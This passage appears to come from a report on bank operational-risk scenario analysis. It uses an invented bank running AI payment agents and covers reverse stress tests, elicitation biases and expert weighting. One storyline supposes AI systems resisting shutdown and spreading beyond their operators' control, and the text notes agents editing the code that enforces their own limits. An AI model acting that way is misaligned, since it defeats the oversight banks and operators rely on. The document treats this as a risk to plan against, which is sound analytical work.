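Here *r* is the list of values that the risk factors, such as interest rates and GDP, take in the scenario, and μ is the list of their averages. Cov is the covariance matrix, which records how much each factor varies and how the factors move together. The result is roughly the number of standard deviations between the scenario and normal conditions, after allowing for correlation. A larger distance means a less plausible scenario.

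With two factors, each rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula becomes

*d* = √[(*x*² − 2ρ*xy* + *y*²) / (1 − ρ²)]

where *x* and *y* are the two shocks and ρ is their correlation. Suppose that *x* is a rise in unemployment, *y* is a fall in house prices, and their past correlation is 0.8. If both get worse by two standard deviations, the shock is (2, 2), and *d* = √[(4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36] = 2.1. If unemployment rises by the same amount but house prices go up, the shock is (2, −2), and *d* = √[(4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36] = 6.3.

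The individual moves are the same size in both cases, so the difference in distance comes entirely from the past correlation. If the factors follow a normal distribution, the chance of a shock at least 2.1 from the centre is about 11%, and the chance of one at least 6.3 away is about 2 in a billion. With a correlation of zero, both shocks would be 2.8 from the centre. If a crisis turned the correlation from 0.8 to −0.8, the distances of 2.1 and 6.3 would swap.

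Breuer and colleagues then chose a maximum distance, *k*, and had a computer search every scenario within it for the one with the lowest expected profit. They fixed the distance rather than the probability because fixing the probability makes the answer depend on how many factors the analyst includes. In their example, two risk managers describe the same bond portfolio, one with 150 factors and the other with 310. Both use a 95% region, but the second manager finds a maximum loss 1.4 times as large.

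They tried the search on a model portfolio of loans in Swiss francs, worth €1 million in total, to fairly risky borrowers. The expected profit was €16,001. A 3% fall in GDP, which lies at a distance of 5.42, reduced it only to €15,950. But the worst scenario at the same distance produced a loss of €98,101, more than the €80,000 of capital that the rules required for such loans. The main danger was the exchange rate, because a stronger franc makes the loans harder to repay, and a test of the recession alone would have missed it.

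For safer borrowers, the worst scenario within a distance of 4 was a fall in the franc, which still left a profit of €13,859. When more severe shocks were allowed, up to a distance of 6, the worst scenario was instead a rise in the franc, with a loss of €135,203. A bank that only stretches the Friday evening event from two hours to four could likewise miss a worse event of a different kind.

However, the method needs a distribution, which Breuer and colleagues estimated from historical data. For loss of control, the factors might be the share of agents affected, the time before anyone notices, and the number of other banks with the same fault. The invented bank has no historical data on any of these. If it entered its record of zero incidents, the estimated variance would be zero, so the covariance matrix would have no inverse and the formula would give no answer.

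Breuer and colleagues argued that their search overcomes the bias towards history because it considers combinations of shocks that have never occurred. That is true of new combinations of familiar factors, but the search can't add a factor that nobody has measured. The bank could ask experts to supply the averages and correlations, but the distance would then measure how far the scenario lies from what those experts already expected. That measure is poorly suited to an event that is dangerous mainly because nobody expected it.

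### Starting from failure

A reverse stress test, which works back from the bank's failure, might go as follows for the invented bank.

1. The team fixes the outcome: the bank loses its entire equity of €20 billion.
2. It works out what would produce a loss of that size. Fifty agents losing €1 million a minute would take almost 14 days. All 2,000 agents, at the same rate per agent, would lose €40 million a minute and take 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours.
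3. It lists what would get in the way, such as spending limits, the cash in the bank's settlement account, the closing times of payment systems and the manual stop. It then looks for a single fault that could defeat several of these at once.
4. Only now does it judge whether the resulting story is plausible.
5. It decides what to change. A cap on the total that all agents together can pay in an hour might be cheap enough to be worth having even if the story is very unlikely.

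The order matters because in an ordinary workshop somebody may dismiss "all 2,000 agents fail overnight" in the first ten minutes. If that happens, nobody calculates that the bank could fail by morning, or checks whether the spending limits and the manual stop run on code that the agents can change. Reverse stress testing delays the plausibility judgement until people have seen how the event would work. A team that finds the story far-fetched at step 4 can still drop it.

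The largest recent example is the European Central Bank's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), which covers 110 banks that the ECB supervises directly. The ECB gave every bank the same outcome, a fall of 3 percentage points in the ratio of its best-quality capital to its risk-weighted assets, and each bank had to devise a geopolitical scenario that would cause it. In a traditional stress test, as the ECB explained when it announced the results, all banks face the same scenario.

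The ECB chose 300 basis points to be slightly worse than past events. The median fall in EU countries' banking crises over the previous 15 to 20 years had been about 225 to 250 basis points. The banks could imagine any event they liked, but the required damage stayed close to what Europe had already experienced. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target.

The scenarios varied widely, from military conflicts and sanctions to broken supply chains, and about a quarter of the banks included a conflict in the Middle East. Some banks needed far larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB pointed out that needing a larger shock could mean either that a bank was safe or that its models weren't sensitive enough. The same doubt would apply if a bank reported that it could find no way for its AI agents to ruin it.

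Losses from operational failures didn't count towards the 300 basis points. The ECB asked about them separately, and 86 banks listed cyberattacks and 44 listed disruption at suppliers. But such losses could be as large. If the invented bank has risk-weighted assets of €130 billion, 300 basis points is €3.9 billion, which the 50 agents would lose in 65 hours. If they started at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody stopped them, they would reach the ECB's target at 11 a.m. on Monday.

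### Three storylines for the invented bank

APRA's guide divides incident handling into five stages: detect, escalate, contain, respond and review. A storyline also needs a cause, a way for the problem to spread and an end point. The cause can stay general because the bank can plan its response without predicting the exact fault.

The **contained incident** is the Friday evening event, in which 50 agents pay the wrong accounts after a supplier's update. The fault stays in payments because other units haven't installed the update. No alarm goes off because each payment is below its limit. After two and a half hours, a customer who has received a large sum by mistake phones the bank, and the duty manager cuts off the agents' access. Some staff make urgent payments by hand while others trace the wrong ones. On Wednesday the bank restarts the agents with the previous version of the model. The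 event ends when the bank has recovered or written off every wrong payment and its records are reliable again.

**Common-model incident.** A similar fault reaches forty banks on the same evening. At the invented bank it affects agents in payments, lending, software and customer service. Staff notice within an hour, but each bank spends the night looking for a mistake of its own. By Saturday afternoon all forty have switched off their agents. The supplier doesn't know when the fault entered the model, so it can't say which earlier version is safe. The invented bank has enough trained staff to make a fifth of its usual payments and can't hire more. It restarts the agents in stages after three weeks, and the event ends two weeks later, when the bank has cleared the backlog.

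**Irrecoverable loss of control.** AI systems at many companies and public bodies act against their operators' wishes and resist attempts to shut them down. They spread to computers that their operators don't control. The bank notices the disruption early but mistakes it for a cyberattack. It switches off its own 2,000 agents, but this doesn't help because people no longer control the telecoms networks and payment systems it depends on. The disruption continues after the bank closes, and no government regains control.

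The contained incident meets the supervisors' standard. It is severe enough because the impact tolerance applies to the disruption to customers, which continues until Wednesday, even though two and a half hours is far below the 24-hour minimum that the Investment Association's library gives for corrupted data. The bank can also take many measures, such as setting an alarm on total payments or training more staff to work by hand.

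The common-model incident belongs in the tests, even if the invented bank expects to fail. A manager could object that it is too severe, since three weeks without the model is 21 times the library's upper limit for losing a systemic technology supplier. The PRA accepts that some firms couldn't maintain their services without power, transport or telecommunications, and the manager might argue that a model used by forty banks is in the same position. That argument is weak because the bank chose to depend on the model, and could pay for a second supplier with a different model or keep an older payment system in working order. The PRA also expects firms to stay within their tolerances whether or not they rely on third parties.

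The ECB's results suggest that banks could underestimate how much their recovery in this scenario would depend on a shared supplier. In that exercise, 40% of the banks planned to sell assets and 22% to raise capital, and the ECB doubted that such plans would all work if many banks tried them at once. It classed technology resilience and cyber recovery, which 74% of the banks listed, as largely independent of outside conditions. That may be reasonable for a bank recovering from its own cyberattack, but in an incident affecting a model that many banks use, they would all be waiting for the same supplier's engineers.

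Irrecoverable loss of control fails the standard because nothing the bank could do after it began would restore the service. For scenarios beyond severe but plausible, the Investment Association advises firms to consider whether any reasonable action would shorten the disruption, and here none would. This shows only that the bank can't plan its recovery, not how likely the event is. The PRA tells firms to concentrate their scenario tests on response and recovery rather than on preventing incidents, so the test excludes anything the bank could do beforehand, such as limiting what its agents can change or reporting near misses to the supplier. These steps are still management actions, though they may reduce the risk only slightly.

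### Whether "plausible" hides a probability

Critics can fairly object that calling a scenario implausible is just calling it too unlikely without giving a number. The Investment Association's working group disagreed, arguing that a scenario can be plausible even if its probability is low. By contrast, *A Severity Function Approach to Scenario Selection* (Mokinski, 2017), which presents a method developed at Germany's central bank, defines a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible probability. Breuer and colleagues' distance measure also ranks scenarios by how unusual they would be.

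The objection is largely right. The working group suggested that a 48-hour supplier outage might stretch plausibility more than a 24-hour one, and it is hard to see what this could mean except that the longer outage is less likely. Leaving out the probability makes the judgement harder to challenge. One manager might take "implausible" to mean less than once in 1,000 years and another less than once in a million years, and they could agree to drop a scenario without discovering the difference.

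Plausibility could instead mean that somebody can explain, step by step, how the event would happen. This requirement is useful, and all three storylines meet it to some degree, but explanations can mislead. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 professional forecasters. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, yet the forecasters who considered it gave estimates about three times as high on average. The added cause made the story more convincing even though it lowered the probability. A storyline with five steps, each with an even chance of following from the one before, has about a 3% chance of happening,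 however naturally it reads.

The reply to the critics is that planning needs a limit. Anyone can make a scenario worse by supposing that the backup also fails, half the staff are ill and the power goes out. A bank that tried to prepare for every imaginable event would run out of money or, more likely, stop taking the exercise seriously. Members of the working group worried that supervisors would keep pushing them towards disproportionate scenarios. Breuer and colleagues described how awkward it is for managers to decide whether to act on an alarming result from a highly implausible scenario.

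That is a good argument for having a limit, but not for keeping it vague. The invented bank could state a rough probability below which it won't plan, and separately record whether any action would help. It would then record irrecoverable loss of control as an event for which it has no recovery plan. To also call the event implausible, someone would have to defend an estimate that its probability is below the stated threshold.

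## Getting estimates from individual experts

In the invented bank's storyline, 50 agents pay the wrong accounts for two and a half hours. The bank needs to estimate how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. Nobody there has seen one, so the operational risk team asks the people who know the payment systems best, a step statisticians call elicitation. The experts' answers depend on both what they know and how the team asks the questions.

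### How the form of the question changes the answer

Just over half the banks in the Basel Committee's 2008 data asked for one frequency and one loss. OSFI, Canada's bank supervisor, asked mathematicians how best to run a scenario workshop. In the resulting paper, *Scenario quantification for operational risk modeling*, the typical workshop answer is a "1 in 5 year event" costing $100,000 to $500,000. This format is quick, but it can be badly ambiguous. Suppose the head of payments says, "Once in 50 years, €150 million at worst," and the bank records that in its register. The entry could mean that the bank loses €150 million once in 50 years. It could also mean that agents get out of control once in 50 years and only the worst 5% of those events cost €150 million or more, so a loss of that size comes once in 1,000 years.

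Percentiles remove this ambiguity. The team asks for the amount that the loss has a 5% chance of falling below, then for the amounts at 50% and 95%. The head of payments might answer €2 million, €20 million and €150 million. However, experts have to be comfortable with percentiles, and *Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk Capital Modelling under Basel II* (2013) warns that many bank managers may lack a sound knowledge of statistics and probability.

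The team can also reverse the question by naming an amount and asking for the chance that the loss exceeds it. The two questions are mathematically equivalent, but people answer them differently. Tversky and Kahneman tested this in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) with 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. One group named values that the true figure was supposed to have only a 10% chance of lying beyond, but it lay beyond them 24% of the time. A second group saw the first group's median values and gave odds against the true figure lying beyond them. Odds of 9 to 1 would have matched the first group's 10%, but the median answer was 3 to 1. On average, the second group gave a 34% chance to events that happened 26% of the time.

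People who choose the amount themselves make extreme outcomes look too rare, while people who judge how likely a given amount is make them look somewhat too common. A bank that mainly fears understating a large loss should probably give experts an amount and ask how likely it is. But these findings come from events with a 10% chance, and the pattern may not hold for events a hundred times rarer.

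Some experts find it easier to choose between bets than to state probabilities. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022) describes a version with a two-coloured wheel. The expert chooses between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if the wheel stops on grey. The facilitator changes the size of the grey area until the expert has no preference, and the grey share of the wheel is then the expert's probability. The grey slice is about 7 degrees wide for a 2% chance, but 0.04 degrees for a 1-in-10,000 chance, which is too thin to see. Nobody would expect to collect a prize after an irrecoverable loss of control, so an expert's choice of bet would not show how likely they think it is.

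### Partition dependence

In another common format, the analyst lists several ranges of loss and the expert divides the probability among them. Partition dependence biases the answers towards an equal split. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen demonstrated the effect in five studies in 2005. It was weaker among people who knew the subject well, but leading decision analysts showed it too.

The form could affect an expert's estimate. Suppose an expert believes 1% of agent failures would cost more than €100 million, but gives an estimate only four-fifths of the way from an equal split to that belief.

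| Ranges on the form | Equal split puts above €100 million | Expert's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €1 million; €1–10 million; €10–100 million; above €100 million | 25% | 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 1% = 5.8% |
| Up to €10 million; €10–100 million; €100 million–1 billion; above €1 billion | 50% | 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8% |

The form's design has almost doubled the estimate without giving the expert any new information. Here the bias makes large losses look more likely. Most of the other biases make them look less likely, but the bank can't count on them to cancel out. The bank could give each version of the form to half its experts and compare their answers to see roughly how much of the estimate came from the form. For loss of control the difference could well be large, since nobody knows the subject well.

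### Anchoring

In the best-known experiment on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to produce a number between 0 and 100. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

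Psychologists measure the strength of the effect with the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index here is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10) = 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

Expertise reduces the influence of a starting value on people's estimates but does not eliminate it. Kaustia, Alho and Puttonen (2008), in *How Much Does Expertise Reduce Behavioral Biases?*, ran three experiments with 300 Scandinavian financial market professionals and 213 university students. A starting value had a very large effect on the students' estimates of long-term stock returns. The effect on the professionals was much smaller, but still large enough to matter economically, even among the more experienced ones.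 The professionals were also unaware that past returns were influencing their expectations, so asking experts whether an earlier figure has swayed them is a weak check.

These studies used single estimates, but a bank needs to know the whole range of possible losses. In *Anchoring and Subjective Belief Distributions*, Holm, Samahita and colleagues (2024) tested whether anchors also affect estimates of a whole range, in an experiment whose hypotheses and analysis plan they had published in advance. They asked 732 Americans about the price of a double room in a four-star hotel in Rome on a particular night. Most participants first had to say whether the average price was above or below an anchor, either $134 or $546. Some then estimated the average, while others drew a histogram of all the prices.

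| | Low anchor | High anchor | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate of the average price | $292 | $481 | 0.53 |
| Mean of the histograms | $339 | $418 | 0.16 |

Drawing the whole distribution cut the effect by more than half. That is encouraging for banks that ask for distributions, though partition dependence may explain some of the improvement. The histogram had 16 equal intervals from $0 to $799, and spreading probability equally across them gives an average of about $400. Both groups' answers moved towards that figure.

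The anchors also made people overconfident about the range of prices. The average standard deviation of the histograms was $151 with no anchor, $141 with the low anchor and $134 with the high one. A bank that mentions any figure, even a very large one, may therefore get a narrower range of losses than if it had mentioned none.

At the invented bank, the likely anchor is last year's largest technology loss. Suppose that was a €12 million loss from a failed software upgrade, and the facilitator opens the session with a slide about it. OSFI warned that reviewing internal and external losses tends to produce estimates that "pivot on past experience". If another session opened with a €212 million loss at a different bank, the anchors would be €200 million apart. With an index between 0.16 and 0.53, the two groups' median estimates would differ by €32 million to €106 million, even though both groups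 were judging the same agents. An index from hotel prices may not apply to payment failures, but the gap could plausibly be that large.

A past loss is real evidence, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, and an expert would be wrong to ignore it. But the €12 million loss came from a different kind of event. Fifty agents that together lost €1 million a minute would exceed it after 12 minutes.

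Other banks' losses can mislead experts in the same way. Ling Cen, Gilles Hilary and K.C. John Wei found that analysts' forecasts of company earnings lean towards the industry median, according to a summary by HKUST (2014), a university in Hong Kong. The analysts therefore underestimated firms with unusually high earnings. The invented bank is unusual in running 2,000 agents on one model, so its experts could estimate too low a loss if they rely on the typical loss at its competitors.

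People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and the median answer was 512. When the same numbers were in reverse order, the median was 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted too little from there. An expert who works out the cost of runaway payments in their head could make the same mistake.

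Something similar happens when experts estimate whether a chain of safeguards will work. In an experiment described by Tversky and Kahneman, most people would rather bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red, although the seven draws succeed only 48% of the time. If stopping the agents takes seven steps, from the first alarm to cancelling the queued payments, and each step independently works 90% of the time, the manual stop fails more often than it works. An expert who anchors on the 90% will probably be much too confident in it.

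### What reduces anchoring

Training seems to help only a little. *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers* (2018) describes one earlier study in which teaching people about biases helped modestly, and another in which it reduced overconfidence but not anchoring. Asking people to argue against the anchor looks more promising. In 2000 Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low figure. When the experts first had to say why the figure might be wrong, the gap between the valuations of those who heard the high figure and those who heard the low one shrank by roughly two-thirds.

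*Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) recommends giving people a better anchor instead of trying to remove anchors altogether. The best anchor is the base rate, meaning how often similar cases have turned out a certain way. A manager planning a railway can look up how far other railways went over budget. No such record exists for loss of control, so this advice is hard to follow when experts estimate its frequency.

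Asking experts for estimates before showing them a past loss is easier when the estimate concerns the size of the loss. The hypothetical bank knows how many agents can make payments and how much each can release per minute, so experts mainly need to estimate how long the event would last. The team can then multiply these numbers in a spreadsheet. Experts can still anchor on the length of the last outage, but they have a single, concrete quantity to debate.

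### Overconfidence in ranges

When people give a range that they are almost sure contains the truth, the range is usually too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman reported that in most studies, the truth fell outside people's 98% ranges about 30% of the time, instead of 2%. Falconer and colleagues cited work in which as few as 65% of experts' 95% ranges contained the true value. For a bank this is perhaps the most damaging bias, because scenario analysis is mainly about the top end of the range.

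Tversky and Kahneman attributed part of the problem to anchoring, since people start from their best guess and move too little in each direction. If that were the whole explanation, facilitators could ask only for the range, without a best guess first. *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?* (Bruza, Welsh and colleagues, 2011) tested this on 307 psychology students, who gave 80% ranges for trivia about Australian football and general knowledge. Students who gave a best guess before each range produced wider ranges than those who gave only the range, the opposite of what the anchoring explanation predicts. Among students who knew a lot about football, the typical width was about 7% of the true value with a best guess first and about 4% without.

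Bruza and colleagues thought that round numbers might explain this. Someone who thinks in hundreds might give a range of 100 to 200, but if they have already given 100 as their best guess, they may stretch the range to 0 to 200. An earlier study found that giving a best guess narrowed ranges, so a bank shouldn't expect much from adding or dropping the request for one. Feedback on past ranges is probably more useful. *Overconfidence and debiasing in the financial industry* (Kaustia and Perttula, 2012) concluded that reducing overconfidence among finance professionals was not easy, "but not impossible either".

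None of these experiments tested bank risk managers estimating operational losses. The 2013 paper on capital modelling found a vast literature on elicitation in fields such as security and ecology, but few published studies of its use in operational risk models. The Scandinavian professionals are the closest substitute. They did much better than the students, but they were estimating stock returns, which many of them deal with at work. A head of payments has no comparable experience with AI agents that won't stop, and may perform more like the students when estimating that risk.

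### Weighting experts by their record

If experts differ in how well they judge uncertainty, the bank could test them and give more weight to those who do it well. In 1991, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, set out a method for this known as the classical model. Experts answer the questions the bank cares about along with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't.

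For each question, the expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% points. These three values create four intervals: below the 5% point, between the 5% and 50% points, between the 50% and 95% points, and above the 95% point. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should fall in them in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst finds the actual proportions, *s*, and measures how far they are from *p*:

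*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)

If an expert is well calibrated, 2*M* × *I*(*s*, *p*) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, where *M* is the number of seed questions. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad by chance.

Suppose that an expert answers 10 seed questions and the true values fall 3, 2, 2 and 3 in the four intervals. Six of the ten lie outside the expert's 90% ranges, when there should be about one. Then

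*I* = 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45) = 1.075 − 0.324 = 0.751

and 2 × 10 × 0.751 = 15.0. The chance of a value at least that large is about 0.002, which is the expert's calibration score. If the true values had fallen 1, 3, 5 and 1, the score would have been 0.71.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score multiplied by the information score, and experts below a chosen calibration cut-off get no weight. If the expert who scored 0.002 on calibration has an information score of 2, and a colleague who scored 0.71 has an information score of 1, the first expert gets about 0.6% of the weight, despite giving much narrower ranges.

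In *Quantifying Operational Risk within Banks according to Basel II*, a master's thesis that Cooke helped to supervise, Bakker (2004) applied the model at a bank that looks after securities for its clients. Ten of the bank's experts attended a training session and then answered 16 seed questions drawn mainly from the bank's records. Half the questions were about conversions of securities and half about coupon and dividend payments.

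| | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 3 | 0.147 | 0.90 | 96% |
| Expert 5 | 0.003 | 1.67 | 4% |
| Expert 2 (the worst calibrated) | 0.000000000004 | 2.14 | 0 |
| All ten, equally weighted | 0.34 | 0.32 | – |
| Combined by performance | 0.43 | 0.76 | – |

Eight of the ten experts scored below 0.0002, even though the questions were about their own department. The equal-weight average of all ten was better calibrated than any individual expert. Weighting the experts by performance gave slightly better calibration and much narrower ranges, but the result came almost entirely from one expert's estimates.

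Bakker used the same 16 questions to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours performance weighting. Abigail Colson and Cooke made a fairer comparison in 2017, using 33 studies and testing the weights on questions they had held back. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that combined calibration and information. They scored higher because their ranges were narrower, but they were less well calibrated, which is a drawback for a bank worried about missing an extreme loss.

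The model was also weakest at estimating extreme losses, which the bank most needed it to do. Bakker's first estimate of the loss at the 99.9% standard was €390 million, for two activities at a bank with a gross income of about €100 million. The software set the top of each distribution 10% beyond the widest range given, including ranges from experts who had zero weight. With the same expert answers, two other assumptions about the part of the distribution above the 95% point gave €11 million and €39 million.

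### Seed questions for loss of control

The classical model needs questions with known answers, but the invented bank has no record of loss of control on which to base them. Falconer and colleagues discussed a similar case, in which a company wants to know the chance that its new security system will fail. The company has no failures to learn from, and failures elsewhere may be only vaguely relevant. The bank therefore has to test its experts on other subjects and hope that their skill carries over to loss of control.

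The bank's drills and logs are the best substitute. The team could ask how many minutes the staff took to cut off 50 agents in an unannounced test, or how many payments the spending limits blocked in March. These questions are close to what the bank needs to know about a contained incident. But agents in a drill don't do anything to avoid being stopped, so the questions don't cover incidents where agents do.

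For a common-model incident, the bank could ask about past failures at shared suppliers, such as the faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike in July 2024, which disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Experts could give ranges for how many firms an update like that affected and how long those firms took to recover. Their answers would show whether they understand how far such failures spread. Famous cases make poor seed questions, though, because some experts will remember the answer.

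Questions about AI incidents at other firms are less relevant than they sound. For example, the number of incidents a public database added last quarter depends heavily on what firms disclose and what the database's editors include. An expert asked to estimate that number could score well just by reading the database.

Questions about capability dates, such as when an AI model will first pass a certain test, have clear answers, but the answers are not independent. An expert who underestimates the pace of progress may give dates that are too late on all ten questions, so that every true date falls below the expert's 5% point. The calibration score would then be less than one in a trillion, as if the expert had made ten separate mistakes instead of one. An expert can also be very good at predicting what AI models will be able to do without knowing whether a bank's staff could stop those models.

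Bakker's results suggest that such skill may carry over poorly. Expert 6 had the worst calibration score of the ten on conversions, at 0.00000004, but tied for the best on coupon and dividend payments, at 0.185. With only eight questions on each, luck may explain some of the difference. Still, if a good score on one kind of securities work is such weak evidence of skill at another kind in the same department, a good score on capability dates is weak evidence of skill at estimating loss of control.

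Even perfect seed questions would test only how well an expert judges ordinary outcomes. With 20 questions, about one correct answer should fall above a well-calibrated expert's 95% point, so the invented bank can at least notice a serious problem there. It would need 1,000 questions to expect even one above the 99.9% point. The bank can reasonably use scores from drills to weight estimates of how long its staff would take to stop the agents. It has no such basis for weighting estimates of how often an irrecoverable loss of control would happen, and using scores from other questions would make those estimates seem more reliable than they are.

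## Reaching a group estimate

Suppose the invented bank wants a single figure for how often a common-model incident would happen. Its operational risk team runs a workshop with the chief operating officer, the heads of payments, software and procurement, and an outside AI researcher. Real workshops can be larger. Meyer and Seibt, in *Biases in scenario analyses and how to mitigate them*, describe one in which more than ten senior managers assessed a single scenario. They estimate that an hour of ten such people's time costs €30,000 to €50,000, so there is pressure to finish quickly.

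The facilitator reads out the storyline and asks how often it might happen. The chief operating officer, the most senior person there, speaks first and suggests once in 500 years. The head of payments was going to say once in 100 years but agrees that 500 sounds about right. The researcher was thinking of once in 20 years but says only that it might happen a little more often than once in 500. The heads of software and procurement think it is rarer but don't object. The facilitator writes down "1 in 500" and moves on to the cost. A week later, an independent reviewer receives a record that lists the five participants and a single estimate, with no sign that they disagreed.

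People may have deferred to the most senior person, mentioned only what everyone already knew, or skewed their estimates to suit their own interests. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Following the group

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that people will give an obviously wrong answer if everyone else in the room does. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated his experiment with 210 people in Switzerland. Each participant sat with five actors and said aloud which of three lines matched a reference line. When the actors gave the same wrong answer, participants gave a wrong answer 33% of the time. Paying for correct answers reduced this to 25%. On political questions, 38% of answers conformed to the group's.

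None of the actors was the participant's boss, and the correct answer was visible on a screen. In a workshop, bosses are present and no one can see the correct answer, so the pressure to conform could be stronger. Raising the stakes may not reduce that pressure. Franzen and Mader describe a small earlier experiment in which rewards reduced conformity on easy tasks but increased it on hard ones, and estimating the frequency of a common-model incident is a hard task.

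People's estimates can converge even when nobody pressures them to agree. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, put 144 students in separate cubicles and paid them for accurate estimates of facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. On four of the six questions, students saw either the average for their group of 12 or everyone's estimates before revising their own. On those questions, their estimates converged over five rounds and their confidence rose, but the group's combined estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

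### Facts that only one person knows

Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* gives an example in which three judges choose between two candidates. Candidate A has six strengths and three weaknesses, and candidate B has the reverse. Each judge knows all of A's weaknesses and all of B's strengths, but only two of A's strengths and two of B's weaknesses. All three therefore prefer B, and will continue to unless they pool what each of them alone knows. According to a meta-analysis of 65 studies of this kind of task, cited in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when information was split among members than when every member had all of it.

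At the invented bank, everyone knows that the agents have spending limits and that the supplier has never had a serious incident. Only the head of software knows that the agents can edit the code that enforces those limits. Only the head of payments knows that most other banks in the payment system have bought the same model, and only the head of procurement knows that the contract lets the supplier update every customer at once. Only the researcher knows that a flaw can pass the supplier's tests and appear weeks later. Together, these facts might make the incident look more likely than any of the five had thought, but nobody will combine them if the group discusses only the spending limits and the supplier's good record.

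### Estimates that have consequences

Motivational bias can push estimates in either direction. The head of procurement chose the supplier and would share the blame for a high estimate, and the head of software might have to accept new controls, so both have reason to prefer a low one. The head of payments could use a high estimate to ask for more staff, and Meyer and Seibt worried about managers using scenarios to get larger budgets. Some firms show experts how much capital their answers imply. This helps catch absurd totals, but it also lets people adjust their answers until they like the result.

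Interests can affect judgement even when people are trying to be accurate. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave people the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, assigned them to opposing sides, and paid them for correctly predicting what a judge would award. Among people who knew their side before reading the file, those on the plaintiff's side predicted about $18,600 more than those on the defendant's. Among people who learned their side only after reading it, the gap was about $6,900. The bank's experts would probably be less biased if they studied the scenario before learning how the bank would use the figure, though senior managers can usually guess how it will be used.

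The evidence of this bias at banks concerns loans. In 2018 Matthew Plosser and João Santos compared the default probabilities that different US banks assigned to the same borrowers. Banks with less capital tended to give lower probabilities, which reduced the amount of capital they needed. Operational scenarios are harder to check in this way because banks rarely estimate the same event. The problem is still current. ORX, an association through which banks share data on operational losses, held a session on "gaming" in scenario workshops after a member raised it, according to its *Scenarios Working Group January Discussions* (2026).

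### Why agreement is weak evidence

A reviewer might take comfort from the fact that all five people accepted the same figure. Lorenz and colleagues used an identity that shows why this can be a mistake:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their estimates

Suppose the true frequency is once in 100 years, and two experts estimate once in 1,000 and once in 100,000. Expressed as powers of ten, the true value is 2, the estimates are 3 and 5, and their average is 4. The experts' squared errors are 1 and 9, which average 5. Subtracting the variance of their estimates, which is 1, gives the group's squared error of 4. Now suppose the experts talk and both settle on once in 10,000. Their average squared error falls to 4 and the variance falls to 0, so the group's squared error is still 4. The bank's figure is as wrong as before, and the bank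 no longer sees the disagreement that might have warned it of the error.

Discussion can also make people more confident without good reason. Navajas, Armand and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, asked 650 students to estimate the prices of eight paintings, discuss four of them in groups of five, and then revise all eight estimates privately. Their estimates converged, and their confidence rose about as much for the four paintings they had not discussed as for the four they had, so better arguments about particular paintings can't explain the whole increase.

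Discussion did better in other experiments. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, asked students 16 factual questions, let groups of eight to ten discuss each one online for 90 seconds, and then asked for a second private estimate. Individuals became significantly more accurate on 12 of the 16 questions, while people who answered twice without discussion improved on none. Some of the gain may come from members moving towards the middle, as in the example above, because the comparison measured individuals' errors. But these students could also explain their reasons, whereas participants in Lorenz and colleagues' experiment saw only numbers.

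### Procedures that help

The easiest remedy is to collect private estimates before the group discusses them. Each expert writes down a frequency and the reasons for it, and the facilitator keeps the originals. The Actuary Magazine's *Calculated Risk* (2017) recommends using a workshop only to explain the scenario, then collecting loss estimates individually. The article promotes a commercial tool and doesn't measure how much the method improves estimates, but the method stops people from repeating their boss's estimate.

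Anonymous voting during the meeting is quicker, but it protects people less in a small group. If only one of the five participants is an AI researcher, the others can guess who chose "once in 20 years". Anonymity also does nothing about self-interest, and may make it easier to submit a figure that nobody could defend aloud.

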